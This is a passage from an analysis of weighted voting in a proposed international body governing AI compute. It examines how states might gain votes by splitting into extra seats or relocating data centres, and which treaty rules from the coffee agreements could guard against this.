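The lower limit for the Shapley–Shubik index has a short proof. If the original member is the pivot in some order of the members, one of its two parts is the pivot when they take its place, whichever part comes first. The number of favourable orders therefore at least doubles, while the total number of orders grows by a factor of n + 1. The split with a quota of five reaches this limit. Aziz and colleagues do not know whether any split reaches the limit for the Banzhaf index.

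In the central compute example, a unanimity rule gives each of the four members an index of 25%. If the United States split into two members, their combined index would be 40%. This 1.6-fold increase is the largest that such a split can produce under the Shapley–Shubik index with four original members. But the split would raise only the index and give the American government no new power, because it could already block any motion and would still need every other member to pass one.

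The largest apparent loss is just as misleading. In one of the paper's examples, worked out for twenty members, one member has 40 votes, the other nineteen have one vote each, and the quota is 30, so the large member is a dictator. If it splits into two members with 20 votes each, their combined Banzhaf index is only about 36%, but the formula treats them as independent voters. If one government instructs both, they still decide every vote.

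Gafni and colleagues point out that splitting may not matter for influence over decisions if the parts vote as a bloc, but it can matter when members bargain over payments or other benefits. For instance, two American delegations could each ask for a concession before agreeing to a halt. The vote itself depends on the combined weight, so the gains from caps, basic votes and square roots are more serious than the changes in the indices.

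Gafni and colleagues also consider splits into many parts. They show that the joint Shapley–Shubik index of the members with more than one vote is at most twice their share of the votes, although the Banzhaf index has no such limit. If a capped United States had 25% of the votes and all other members had one vote each, its Shapley–Shubik index could not exceed 50% at any quota. The bound does not restrict the index for an uncapped share of 72%, since twice that is more than 100%.

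Aziz and colleagues prove that finding a beneficial split can be computationally hard under proportional votes, although it becomes much easier when the weights are small whole numbers. This difficulty offers little protection under a cap or a square-root rule, where a government can tell by simple arithmetic that a second seat would help.

### How states could split

States have obtained extra seats before, though they cannot invent members as easily as people can open online accounts. The Soviet Union had separate UN seats for Ukraine and Belarus from 1945. The coffee agreement of 1962 let an importing country register its coffee-exporting dependencies as separate members, so a colonial power could have votes in both the importing and exporting groups. A later coffee agreement, in a text from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, still included territories with separate membership in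 its definition of a member. The 2022 agreement dropped this and counts each party as a single member.

In a trigger body, China might ask for a separate seat for Hong Kong, which is already a member of the World Trade Organization. If Hong Kong had one of China's ten percentage points of compute, square-root weights would give the two seats about a quarter more votes than China has alone (before rescaling). The United States could make a similar request for Puerto Rico or Guam. Other governments could refuse, but perhaps not if China or the United States made its participation conditional on a second seat.

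The EU would not need new states to gain votes. If its 27 members joined the coffee organisation separately with the same imports, they would have about 819 of the importers' 1,000 votes instead of 666, and none would be capped. The coffee agreement prevents this by treating the EU as one member with one set of basic votes. Under square roots, 27 separate members with equal shares of Europe's compute would have more than five times the votes of a single European member, before rescaling. The actual factor would be smaller because the data centres are unevenly distributed.

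A less obvious method is to move data centres to friendly countries. Suppose votes follow the host country, only the United States is capped at 25%, and American companies move 5 of the 72 points to a country that had none. The United States would still have 25% of the votes. The host would receive 11.4%, and China would fall from 26.8% to 22.7%, losing its veto under a 75% threshold. With square roots, the United States would lose few votes by moving a single point, and the host would gain about seventeen times as many.

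The host would be a real government, though, and might vote against Washington. American influence would depend on the host's need for chips, investment and protection. Companies already build data centres abroad for commercial reasons, as in the Gulf, so other members could not easily tell whether a new one was meant to shift votes.

If votes followed ownership, companies could do something similar on paper by transferring chips to foreign subsidiaries. Assigning all chips to the country of the ultimate parent company would prevent the simplest version of this, but it would not settle who controls a joint venture or a company like Megaspeed, whose owners are in doubt.

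Two rules in the 1962 coffee agreement could help protect against extra seats. Exporters that joined as a group had to show a common coffee policy, and the group received only one set of basic votes. The agreement also limited basic votes to 150 in each block of 1,000 votes, so each new member after the thirtieth would reduce everyone's basic votes instead of adding to the total. A trigger body could adopt both rules and require a large majority to admit new members. It could also apply its cap to a country together with its territories, which would cover Hong Kong and Puerto Rico but not independent allies.
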